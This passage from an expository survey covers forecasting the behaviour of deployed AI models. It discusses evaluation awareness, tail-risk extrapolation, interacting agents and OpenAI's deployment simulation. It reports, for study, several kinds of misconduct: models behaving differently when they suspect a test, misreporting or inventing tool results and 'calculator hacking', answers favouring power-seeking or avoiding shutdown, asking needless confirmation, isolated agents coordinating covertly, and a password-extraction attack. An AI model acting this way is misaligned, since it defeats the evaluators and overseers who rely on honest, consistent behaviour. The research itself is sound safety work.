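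Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). A newer set of transcripts, *EvalDetectBench* (2026), contains 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Its tests use fresh transcripts of each model's own behaviour, whereas Needham and colleagues used a fixed collection. Both methods ask the model directly whether a transcript comes from a test. A model might answer correctly when asked and still not take the difference into account during ordinary work.

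Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs that six open models internally distinguish tests from real use. They used 16 pairs of prompts, one stating that a real user was present and the other that an AI evaluator was, to find a direction in each model's internal activity that separated the two. They then used that direction to score real conversations and test questions. In each model's best layer, a randomly chosen test question scored as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Real conversations and test questions also differ in subject and style, so part of this result may reflect those differences rather than recognition of a test.

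When Heidari and colleagues gave the models 1,000 questions from a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of test awareness. The internal signal also hardly predicted which responses would mention a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also finds that leading models rarely mention being tested, and considers it likely that they sometimes recognise a test without saying so. A forecaster who counts only explicit mentions will probably miss many cases of test awareness.

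It is less clear how much test awareness changes behaviour. Heidari and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. They cite Aranguri and Bloom, who link test awareness to more refusals; Schoen and colleagues, who link it to fewer covert actions; and Knecht and colleagues, who found little effect. These studies examined different models and behaviours, so all of them could be right. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

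Experiments that change a model's internal activity but not its prompt give better evidence of cause. Abdelnabi and Salem found that changing the internal signal for test awareness changed how often models complied with harmful requests. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activity to make it behave the same way in a test as with real users. This shows that a developer with access to a model's internals can sometimes remove the difference. But because Hua and colleagues trained this difference into the model deliberately, it may be easier to remove than one that arose by accident.

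Heidari and colleagues recount a safety assessment in which an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading Anthropic model was misaligned. The model had so often mentioned being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

### Why more test items may not help

Suppose the shop's assistant makes an unwarranted promise in 0.1% of responses when it suspects a test and in 2% otherwise. It suspects a test in 99% of test items but in only 5% of real uses. The two behaviour rates are

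testing: 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.12%

real use: 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2% ≈ 1.9%.

The rate in real use is 16 times the rate in testing. With 100,000 test items, the developer would expect about 119 cases, give or take 11. Ten million items would measure the test rate of 0.12% almost exactly, but the forecast for real use would be just as wrong.

The gap between the two rates is

(share suspected in testing − share suspected in use) × (rate when not suspected − rate when suspected),

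or 0.94 × 1.9 percentage points, which is about 1.8 points. It disappears if suspicion is equally common in testing and in use, or if suspicion does not affect the behaviour. The same formula applies to any unrecorded cause that is either present or absent, such as whether a customer is angry.

The developer could correct the forecast with a perfect record of which items made the assistant suspicious. Of the 100,000 items, 1,000 would arouse no suspicion, and about 20 of those would lead to an unwarranted promise. The developer could apply that 2% rate to the 95% of real uses where the assistant suspects nothing, and get close to the right answer. To do this, the developer would need to estimate how common suspicion is in real use and assume that nothing else distinguishes the 1,000 items.

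The correction becomes much less accurate if the record of suspected items is even slightly incomplete. If the developer's method misses 1% of them, it will wrongly add 990 items with a low rate to the 1,000 with a high rate, and the corrected forecast will be about 1.0%, roughly half the true figure. If the method misses half of them, the forecast will be about 0.14%, hardly better than with no correction. Explicit mentions of testing are rare, so a correction that relies on them could easily be this poor.

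Changing the mix of test items is more promising. If only half of them aroused suspicion, the test rate would be 1.05% before any correction, and the developer would have many more informative cases. Past conversations with real users are one source of less suspicious items. Williams and colleagues replayed such conversations, but they still had to check how often the models took them for tests.

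### What to record about the starting state

For another person to reproduce a system's starting state, or to tell whether it has changed, the description should include at least the following:

- The exact model version, because a product name may cover several. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.
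- The temperature, top-p, reasoning effort, and limits on tokens for each call and for the whole task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that higher effort slightly increased how often models exploited flaws in a task, by an amount that varied between models.
- All the instructions the model receives, including those that a coding assistant or other product adds automatically.
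- The full contents of memory, and which parts the software puts in front of the model at the start of a session. In the island experiment, it loaded general knowledge in full but only summaries of past events.
- When the software clears or shortens the conversation, and what remains afterwards.
- Each tool's version, permissions and time limits, as well as its current state, such as open files, running programs, unsent messages and half-finished tasks.
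- The state of the websites, databases and other systems that the tools can reach, with the date and time.
- The safeguards in force and what happens when one of them blocks a response, for example whether another model answers instead.
- The provider and hardware, if known, and any recent outages or changes to the service.
- Who is using the system and for what, including conversations already in progress.
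- Anything that might distinguish a test from real use, such as invented names, empty folders or unusually tidy requests.
- How many times the forecaster ran the system from this state, and how much the results differed.

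## Experiments on rare behaviour, averages and interacting agents

Forecasters may be able to predict how often a system will misbehave over a month even when they cannot predict what it will do next. Their ability to predict this frequency depends on how rare the behaviour is, whether the responses share causes, and whether the systems influence one another.

### Why a total can be easier to predict than one response

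Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a certain harmful answer, and it gives a billion responses in a month. If the responses are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on another, the expected number of cases is 1,000. The standard deviation is

√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.999999) ≈ 32.

The total will almost always fall between 900 and 1,100. The standard deviation is about 3% of the total, but it would be 32% if the forecaster expected only ten cases. The total is no harder to predict if some queries are riskier than others, as long as the forecaster knows the mix.

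However, the forecaster has to know the rate. A developer who tests a million responses and finds one case can conclude only that a billion responses will probably produce between 25 and 5,600 cases (a 95% interval). Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the test rather than from chance after release.

### Responses that share a cause

Real responses are rarely independent. An operator may edit the instructions for every conversation at once, or a news story may lead thousands of people to ask the same question. If each pair of responses has the same correlation, the effective sample size is

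n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation).

The effective sample size is the number of independent responses that would give an equally precise average. A million responses with a correlation of 0.001 between them have an effective sample size of only about 1,000. Collecting more would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.001, which is 1,000.

Even a correlation of 0.001 between responses can make a measured rate much less precise. If the shop's assistant makes unwarranted promises in 2% of responses, a million independent responses would measure that rate to within about 0.03 percentage points, but with the correlation the margin is about 0.9 points. Such a correlation would arise if some shared cause typically moved the rate up or down by 0.44 points from one month to the next.

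Much smaller correlations can affect the totals for rare behaviours. In the example of a billion responses, suppose the chance of the behaviour in each response is 0.5 in a million in half of all months and 1.5 in a million in the other half. The correlation between two responses in the same month is only 0.00000025, yet the month's total will be near 500 or near 1,500. The standard deviation of the total rises from 32 to about 500.

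A developer can look for shared causes by comparing daily counts. If cases are independent and average 100 a day, the counts should have a standard deviation of about 10. If it is 40, something is affecting many responses at once, and the forecast's precision depends more on the number of days observed than on the number of responses.

### Forecasting behaviour that testing has not yet produced

When a test finds no cases of a behaviour, counting gives only an upper limit on its rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by measuring how close it came to producing the behaviour. They use the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single response to a given query shows the behaviour. A query that the model has refused every time so far may still have an elicitation probability of 0.001.

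They use it to define three measures of risk for a deployment of n queries:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one case when the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

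The aggregate risk can be high even if the risk from each query is low. For example, if each of 10,000 queries has a 0.0001 probability of eliciting a behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one will elicit it.

To forecast these measures, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

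ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Here S(ψ) is that share, and a is negative. The score that one query in n exceeds, Q(n), has a share of 1/n by definition, so −ln n = aQ(n) + b. Rearranging gives

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a.

The paper prints −b instead of +b, which appears to be a sign error. They estimate a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it to the size of the deployment.

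On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries adds a fixed amount to the score, which multiplies −ln p by a fixed factor. If the highest elicitation probability is 0.001 in 100 queries and 0.01 in 1,000, −ln p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, so the factor is 2/3.

| Number of queries | −ln p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 |
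| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 |

The behaviour may never have occurred in the 1,000 test queries, yet the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce it about one time in eight. This forecast depends heavily on the few highest scores. If the highest probability in the 1,000 queries had been 0.005, the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.04, and with a highest probability of 0.02 it would be 0.29. Fitting ten scores instead of two reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

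The straight line has some theoretical support. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the distribution of the largest of many independent draws tends towards one of three families. The line follows from one of them, the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues justify choosing this family by analogy with how language models improve with longer training, and by how well it fits.

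The main experiments tested whether models would give instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both (the versions before training as assistants). Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

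The simpler forecast used for comparison fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries, so it relies mostly on typical ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Line through the highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
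| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The method clearly beats the baseline, but its average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50. Much of that error comes from a minority of very bad forecasts. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the method's average error by 0.68 and the baseline's by 0.08.

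The method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased forecast would be too low about half the time, so the method tends to overestimate the risk. Underestimates are usually more dangerous, because they can lead a developer to release a system that needs more work.

They also tested behaviour that no user was trying to provoke. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then answered multiple-choice questions under those instructions. Some answers involved seeking power or avoiding being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the baseline. Their advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not. There the errors were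 0.14 and 0.18. A model's choice between two listed answers may also be a poor guide to what an agent does with real tools.

### How often one query goes wrong

Most of the experiments on dangerous substances measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because a computer can calculate that in a single step. A model can word the same harmful information in many other ways, so the true elicitation probability may be much higher. Jones and colleagues repeated the test on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers per query and searching them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

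Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made such measurements on a larger scale. They sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models and had another model judge the answers. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of 10,000 randomly drawn answers was harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The safety ranking of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B reversed as the number of answers grew, so a test with one answer per request can identify the wrong model as safer for a heavily used service.

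The higher figures may partly reflect mistakes by the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never misbehaved. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can make mistakes. However, the same judge assessed all five models and their figures differed, which suggests that judge error does not fully explain the figures.

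Drawing 10,000 answers per request is expensive, so they also used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, drew answers from the altered model, and gave each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model.

For example, a harmful answer with a probability of 0.00002 under the original model and 0.2 under the altered model gets a weight of 0.0001. The average weight across all sampled answers, with harmless ones counted as zero, estimates the original model's elicitation probability. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals, which outside forecasters usually lack.

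Ordinary rewording changed these probabilities greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the paraphrase that gave the highest estimate. That maximum overstates the effect of a typical paraphrase, but a measurement on one wording is clearly a poor forecast of how the model will respond to users who phrase the request differently.

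Many such measurements together can still support a forecast. Using 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases, Angell and colleagues accurately predicted how likely the remaining 70% were to include a query above a given level of risk. This was a fairly easy test because the random split put paraphrases of the same request in both sets. A forecast for requests on new subjects would be harder.

### When the extrapolation fails

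Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They hope that past use will often represent future use, but note that attackers adapt and people find new uses for a model. Their deployments were at most a few thousand times the size of the test, whereas a popular service may handle billions of queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on messages that real users had sent to chatbots and the dataset's moderators had marked as toxic. They measured risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. With only 44 messages, the method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the median underestimate ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of 246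 across models, with no clear trend by model size.

Schwarzer and Niekum picked the worst deployment size for each model and used less than half the smallest number of queries in the original experiments, which makes their results weaker evidence against the method. But the results still show that the method's tendency to overestimate is not a dependable safety margin.

They trace the error to several causes. Chance variation among the few highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, because of the way the method places those scores on the line. If the true relation is curved, the forecast can be too high or too low. If a rare kind of query is much riskier than the rest and the test contains no queries of that kind, the forecast will be too low.

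One of their experiments isolates this last cause. They told a model to keep a password secret, then tried to extract it. About 0.32% of the attempts contained text that a program had optimised to defeat the model. If the attempts are independent draws, a test of 44 attempts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 attempts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test contains none, the line describes only ordinary attempts, and fitting it more carefully cannot reveal the optimised ones.

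The error grew when test and deployment differed systematically. When the test contained only the mildest kind of attempt and the deployment contained the other kinds, the typical error rose from about 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions of queries can be almost identical by common overall measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases. So even if this month's queries look much like last month's, a developer has little assurance about the riskiest ones.

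The method can also overestimate. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 real conversations to forecast the highest value in 50,000, the average forecast was too high for four of five quantities, including answer length and toxicity. Some quantities seem to have a maximum, but the straight line continues past it. A developer should therefore test the method separately for each behaviour, by hiding part of the data and forecasting it from the rest.

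The researchers' remedy is to train the model on many simulated pairs of tests and deployments, adjusting it so that each test gives a more accurate forecast. In the password experiment, this reduced the typical error from a factor of more than 50 to a factor of less than 2, and the model also became much less likely to reveal the password. An earlier version without a safeguard also improved the forecast, but it raised the highest probability of revealing the password from 0.11 to over 0.5, because a model can become easier to forecast by failing more consistently. The method has been tried only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and mostly on artificial tasks.

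Another approach fixes the distribution of queries in advance and estimates the probability that a query drawn from it leads to severe behaviour. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this for extremely long and extremely repetitive answers. The researchers generate prompts from random numbers, keep those with the most severe results, create variations that are at least as severe, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth twice, and 30% of the prompts then reach the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.003. As few as 200 queries can be enough, and the method needs no access to the model's internals.

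The estimates vary considerably with the source of the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use. The estimates are suitable for comparing models on equal terms, but forecasting a deployed system's behaviour requires the queries its users will send. Replayed conversations come closer to those queries, but there are usually too few of them to include the rarest failures.

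### Averages and individual tasks

Ordinary successes and failures are common enough to count, but an average rate still says little about which tasks will fail. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, addresses this by giving each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) applies it to language models, with the simplest version being

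probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A model with an ability of 1 succeeds on 73% of tasks of difficulty 0 and 27% of tasks of difficulty 2. If half the tasks are of each kind, its average success rate is 50%, which differs from its rate on either kind.

The formula assumes a single ability, so a model that is better at one kind of task must be better at all of them. The paper argues that planning involves two distinct abilities. If so, two models with the same average could succeed on different tasks, like the self-driving systems that coped with different road conditions.

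*Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses the same theory to predict which programming tasks an AI agent will solve. It finds that an agent's ability is the sum of two parts, one for the model and one for the scaffold, the software that lets the model read files and run commands. If a model contributes 1.2 and a scaffold 0.4, a forecaster who has seen each only in other combinations would give the pair a 40% chance of solving a task of difficulty 2. Predictions of a task's difficulty improve when they use the state of the code and the tests that a solution must pass, as well as the task's written description.

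Even if abilities add, the same gain in ability adds fewer percentage points to a success rate that is already high. One extra unit of ability raises a success rate from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%. ARC Prize's finding that the effect of reasoning effort depended on the harness seems to conflict with adding abilities. But part of the difference between the harnesses could be due to one of them already being close to a perfect score.

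A model's success on one task can be a poor guide to its success on another that looks similar. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examined models that estimate facts about people, such as their answers to a survey question, without any training examples. Models that predicted some facts well often did poorly on others in the same dataset. Models' ratings of their own skill at a task were also comparatively unreliable.

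Its estimates for individual people were more useful than this suggests. They were poorly calibrated, but the models were more accurate where their estimates were more extreme. A company could act on the most extreme estimates and send the other cases to a human reviewer.

### Opposite changes within an average

An average can stay the same while the behaviour changes in every group. Suppose the shop compares two versions of its assistant over 100,000 conversations each and counts the unwarranted promises.

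| Customers | Conversations | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90,000 | 900 (1.0%) | 450 (0.5%) |
| Angry | 10,000 | 500 (5.0%) | 950 (9.5%) |
| All | 100,000 | 1,400 (1.4%) | 1,400 (1.4%) |

A forecast of "no change" would be exactly right for the total but badly wrong for both groups. It would also be wrong for the total if the mix of customers changed. For example, if a delivery problem doubled the share of angry customers to 20%, the rate would rise to 1.8% for the old version and 2.3% for the new one.

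A change in the mix of customers can also make the overall rate rise when the rate in each group falls. Suppose instead that the new version lowers the rate from 1.0% to 0.9% among calm customers and from 5.0% to 4.5% among angry ones. If the share of angry customers also rises from 10% to 20%, the overall rate rises from 1.4% to 1.62%. The shop might then withdraw a version that was better for both groups. Forecasting each group's rate and weighting the rates by the expected mix avoids both mistakes.

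It is difficult to know which groups to separate. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studied how models explain tool failures as those failures become rarer. The predicted pattern did not appear in the pooled data. When the researchers split the data by how they had prompted the model for an explanation, the pattern appeared in only one of five conditions. Pooling may have hidden a real effect, but five separate tests, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, have a 23% chance of producing at least one, so such a finding needs to be tested on new data.

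### Agents that influence one another

When agents read one another's work, their behaviour can become correlated without any outside cause. The thirteen agents on the simulated island worked separately, so when one wrongly recorded that climbing was a dead end, the other twelve were unaffected. If they had shared their notes, the mistake could have kept all thirteen on the ground.

A simple model shows how badly averaging can then fail. Suppose each agent on a project must choose between two ways of naming files. A shared board starts with one note for each way. Each agent in turn draws a note at random, follows it, puts it back and adds another note for the same way. Before any notes are drawn, every agent has a 50% chance of choosing either way, yet the final share choosing the first way is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The correlation between any two agents is 1/3, so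 by the formula for effective sample size, the average over a million of them varies about as much as the average over three independent agents.

The starting state matters greatly in this model, but only early on. Once the board holds 100 notes, 70 of them for the first way, the final share will probably be between 61% and 79%. A forecaster can do well after seeing those first choices, but has no useful information about the outcome at the beginning.

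Unwanted behaviour can spread in a similar way. Suppose agents in a large group take a forbidden shortcut 100 times on their own, and each case, including each copy, leads others to copy it m times on average. If the number of direct copies follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, the totals are as follows.

| Copies per case, m | Expected total | Standard deviation |
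|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 316 |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 894 |

If m reaches 1, only the size of the group limits the expected total. Tests of single agents can measure the 100 original cases very accurately, but they cannot measure m. Near the bottom of the table, a small error in m matters more than any realistic error in the original rate. For example, a forecaster who estimates m as 0.9 when it is 0.95 will predict half the true number of cases.

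Keeping agents apart would set m to zero, but a developer has to check that the separation works. In August 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated and coordinated during a test.

Influence between agents can also make a total easier to predict. If one agent's mistake prompts others to check their work, the agents' mistakes are negatively correlated. With a correlation of −0.0005, the average over a thousand agents is about as predictable as the average over 2,000 independent ones. Something similar may have steadied the total mass of the competing species in the ecological simulation.

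Forecasters should therefore predict how interacting agents behave as a group. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a video game in which teams of AI agents compete. It proposes predicting the result of a match from the line-ups of both teams, without combining separate predictions of each agent's moves.

The number of groups then determines how much a test can show. A developer who runs 1,000 agents together once has a single result, however many messages the agents produce. Running 20 separate groups of 50 gives 20 results and shows roughly how much groups differ. But the smaller groups may behave differently from a large one, particularly if each agent can influence more of the others as the group grows. Running groups of 50, 100 and 200 would show whether the behaviour rate changes with size, though extending that trend to thousands of agents would be another extrapolation.

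## Forecasts checked against real use after release

Experiments on copies of a system show how its behaviour varies, but a forecast of that behaviour can only be checked against real use. OpenAI has published a detailed check against real use for deployment simulation, its method of replaying past conversations with an unreleased model. The method predicted large changes in behaviour fairly well, but on its main test it did no better than a forecast of "no change".

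### How deployment simulation works

Suppose a developer plans to replace model Y with model X. Williams and colleagues proceed in five steps:

1. They draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, delete the rest, and call what remains a prefix.
2. Model X writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
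3. An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. They add any new kinds to their list, fix a way of measuring each behaviour, and measure how often it occurs in the new replies. That rate is the forecast.
5. After the release of X, they measure its real conversations in the same way and compare the two rates.

A developer can test a shop's new assistant on messages that customers sent to the old one, such as a complaint that a parcel was late again, without showing customers the new answers. The developer then doesn't have to guess what customers ask. Angry customers also appear in the sample as often as they wrote in, even if nobody recorded their anger, so the method accounts for many omitted variables without the developer having to identify them.

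The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine included misreporting what a tool had returned. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in every real or simulated conversation.

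The study compared the forecasts with two baselines: "no change" from the previous model, and Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI already used Challenging Prompts in release decisions, but the set covers only nine of the 20 behaviours.

### Predicting the direction of change

The study included three changes of model, so the nine behaviours covered by both methods gave 27 changes to predict. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so for 7 (54%). Across all tracked behaviours, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

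On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than a coin toss.

The simulation's advantage in predicting large changes came from only two behaviours, extremism and help with violent wrongdoing. None of the four models produced extremist content in response to the Challenging Prompts, so that test could not predict a change, although the real rate changed by a factor of at least 2.5 each time. Small test sets have this weakness, and random samples of hundreds of thousands of conversations help to overcome it. But an advantage on two behaviours is weak evidence that the simulation would do better on a new one.

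Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of change by comparing the simulated rates for two models, which cancels some of the simulation's errors. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, hateful content rose from 17.8 to 39.0 cases per 100,000 replies in real use, and from 14.3 to 25.1 in simulation. Both simulated rates were too low, but the predicted direction was right.

### Predicting the rate itself

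The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the study's most demanding test. The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies and multiplicative errors. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses a web-browsing tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of forecast | Error of "no change" |
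|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The rate of misreported tool results more than tripled, and the simulation predicted it to within 5%. The rate of calculator hacking also more than tripled, but the simulation gave a figure 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

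OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 across all the forecasts in the series. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5 for both the simulation and a forecast of "no change".

The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts for three models. Some behaviours are always much more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate strongly with the outcome, so the correlation should also be compared with that of the "no change" forecast. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for "no change".

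For the main test, Williams and colleagues used a score based on how probable each forecast made the observed counts. If the forecast is p and the observed rate is r, the average penalty per reply is

−[r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)],

which is smallest when p equals r. This score gives more weight to common behaviours than a multiplicative error does. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of only 2.5, yet it set the simulation back further against "no change" than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking did.

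The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher than that of "no change". To test whether chance could explain the difference, Williams and colleagues calculated the average of the 20 differences in penalty under every possible combination of plus and minus signs. If the methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time (p = 0.66). The test therefore doesn't support the claim that the simulation is more accurate. It doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good either, because a few common behaviours dominate the average. With fabricated facts excluded, the simulation would have had the lower average penalty.

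The simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than last month's figures for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A forecast of "no change" is bound to do well on behaviours that hardly change. Large changes matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but nobody can select those 11 behaviours in advance. A developer who acts on every forecast will therefore also act on some that are less accurate than last month's figures.

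### How blind the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They first looked at the outcomes on 21 April, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit the results. However, the forecasts in the main analysis were made after OpenAI had decided to release the model.

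After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two mistakes. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made "no change" look much worse than it was. They had also miscalculated the Challenging Prompts forecasts. The table shows the p-values at each stage, with smaller values being stronger evidence for the simulation.

| Forecasts | Against "no change" | Against Challenging Prompts |
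|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but blind to outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with both mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Both corrections made the researchers' own method look worse, and publishing them makes the rest of the study easier to trust. The researchers also say that the final result against Challenging Prompts does not count as confirmation, because it depends on a correction they made after seeing the outcomes.

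Challenging Prompts was also a weak baseline for predicting rates. It measures how often a model fails on difficult prompts, so Williams and colleagues had to convert its scores into rates in real use. For each behaviour, they fitted a line to the scores and rates of just three earlier models. The predicted rate for extremism was 0.1 cases per 100,000, while the real rate was 4.6.

### Where the errors came from

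A replay can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations change between one model and the next. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. Any difference between that replay and real use must come from the environment or from chance, since the model and the conversations are the same. The researchers then compared this replay with GPT-5.4's replay of GPT-5.2's conversations, where only the conversations differ.

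The two errors multiply, so they can partly cancel. Suppose the shop's new assistant makes unwarranted promises in 12 of every 100,000 real conversations. A replay of those conversations gives 6, and a replay of the old assistant's conversations gives 9. The replay environment halved the rate and the older conversations raised it by half, so the forecast of 9 is too low by a factor of 1.33 instead of 2.

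For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect this was mainly because they generated the simulated replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT's users, a problem they have since fixed. Calculator hacking depends on a browsing tool, so a flawed copy of the product could plausibly affect it more than most other behaviours.

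This is encouraging, because a developer can improve its software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. But conversations may have mattered little here only because the successive models were used in much the same product. Williams and colleagues warn that the results do not show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

Part of the environment's error can be removed without better software. If the simulation understates the old model and the new one by the same factor, the developer can multiply the old model's real rate by the simulated change:

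corrected forecast = real rate of old model × (simulated rate of new model ÷ simulated rate of old model).

For hateful content, this gives 17.8 × (25.1 ÷ 14.3), or 31 cases per 100,000, which is closer to the real rate of 39.0 than the original forecast of 25.1 was. Across the nine behaviours for which Williams and colleagues list all the necessary rates, the median error falls from about 1.5 to about 1.25, compared with 1.35 for "no change". Nine behaviours and one model are too few to show that the correction works, and a fair test would require a developer to register it in advance.

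### Variation within a single release

Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates of model behaviours and found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more while one model was in use than it changed from that model to the next. Replacing the model made the bigger difference only for the behaviours that varied most. They left GPT-5.4 out of this comparison because its data covered only two weeks.

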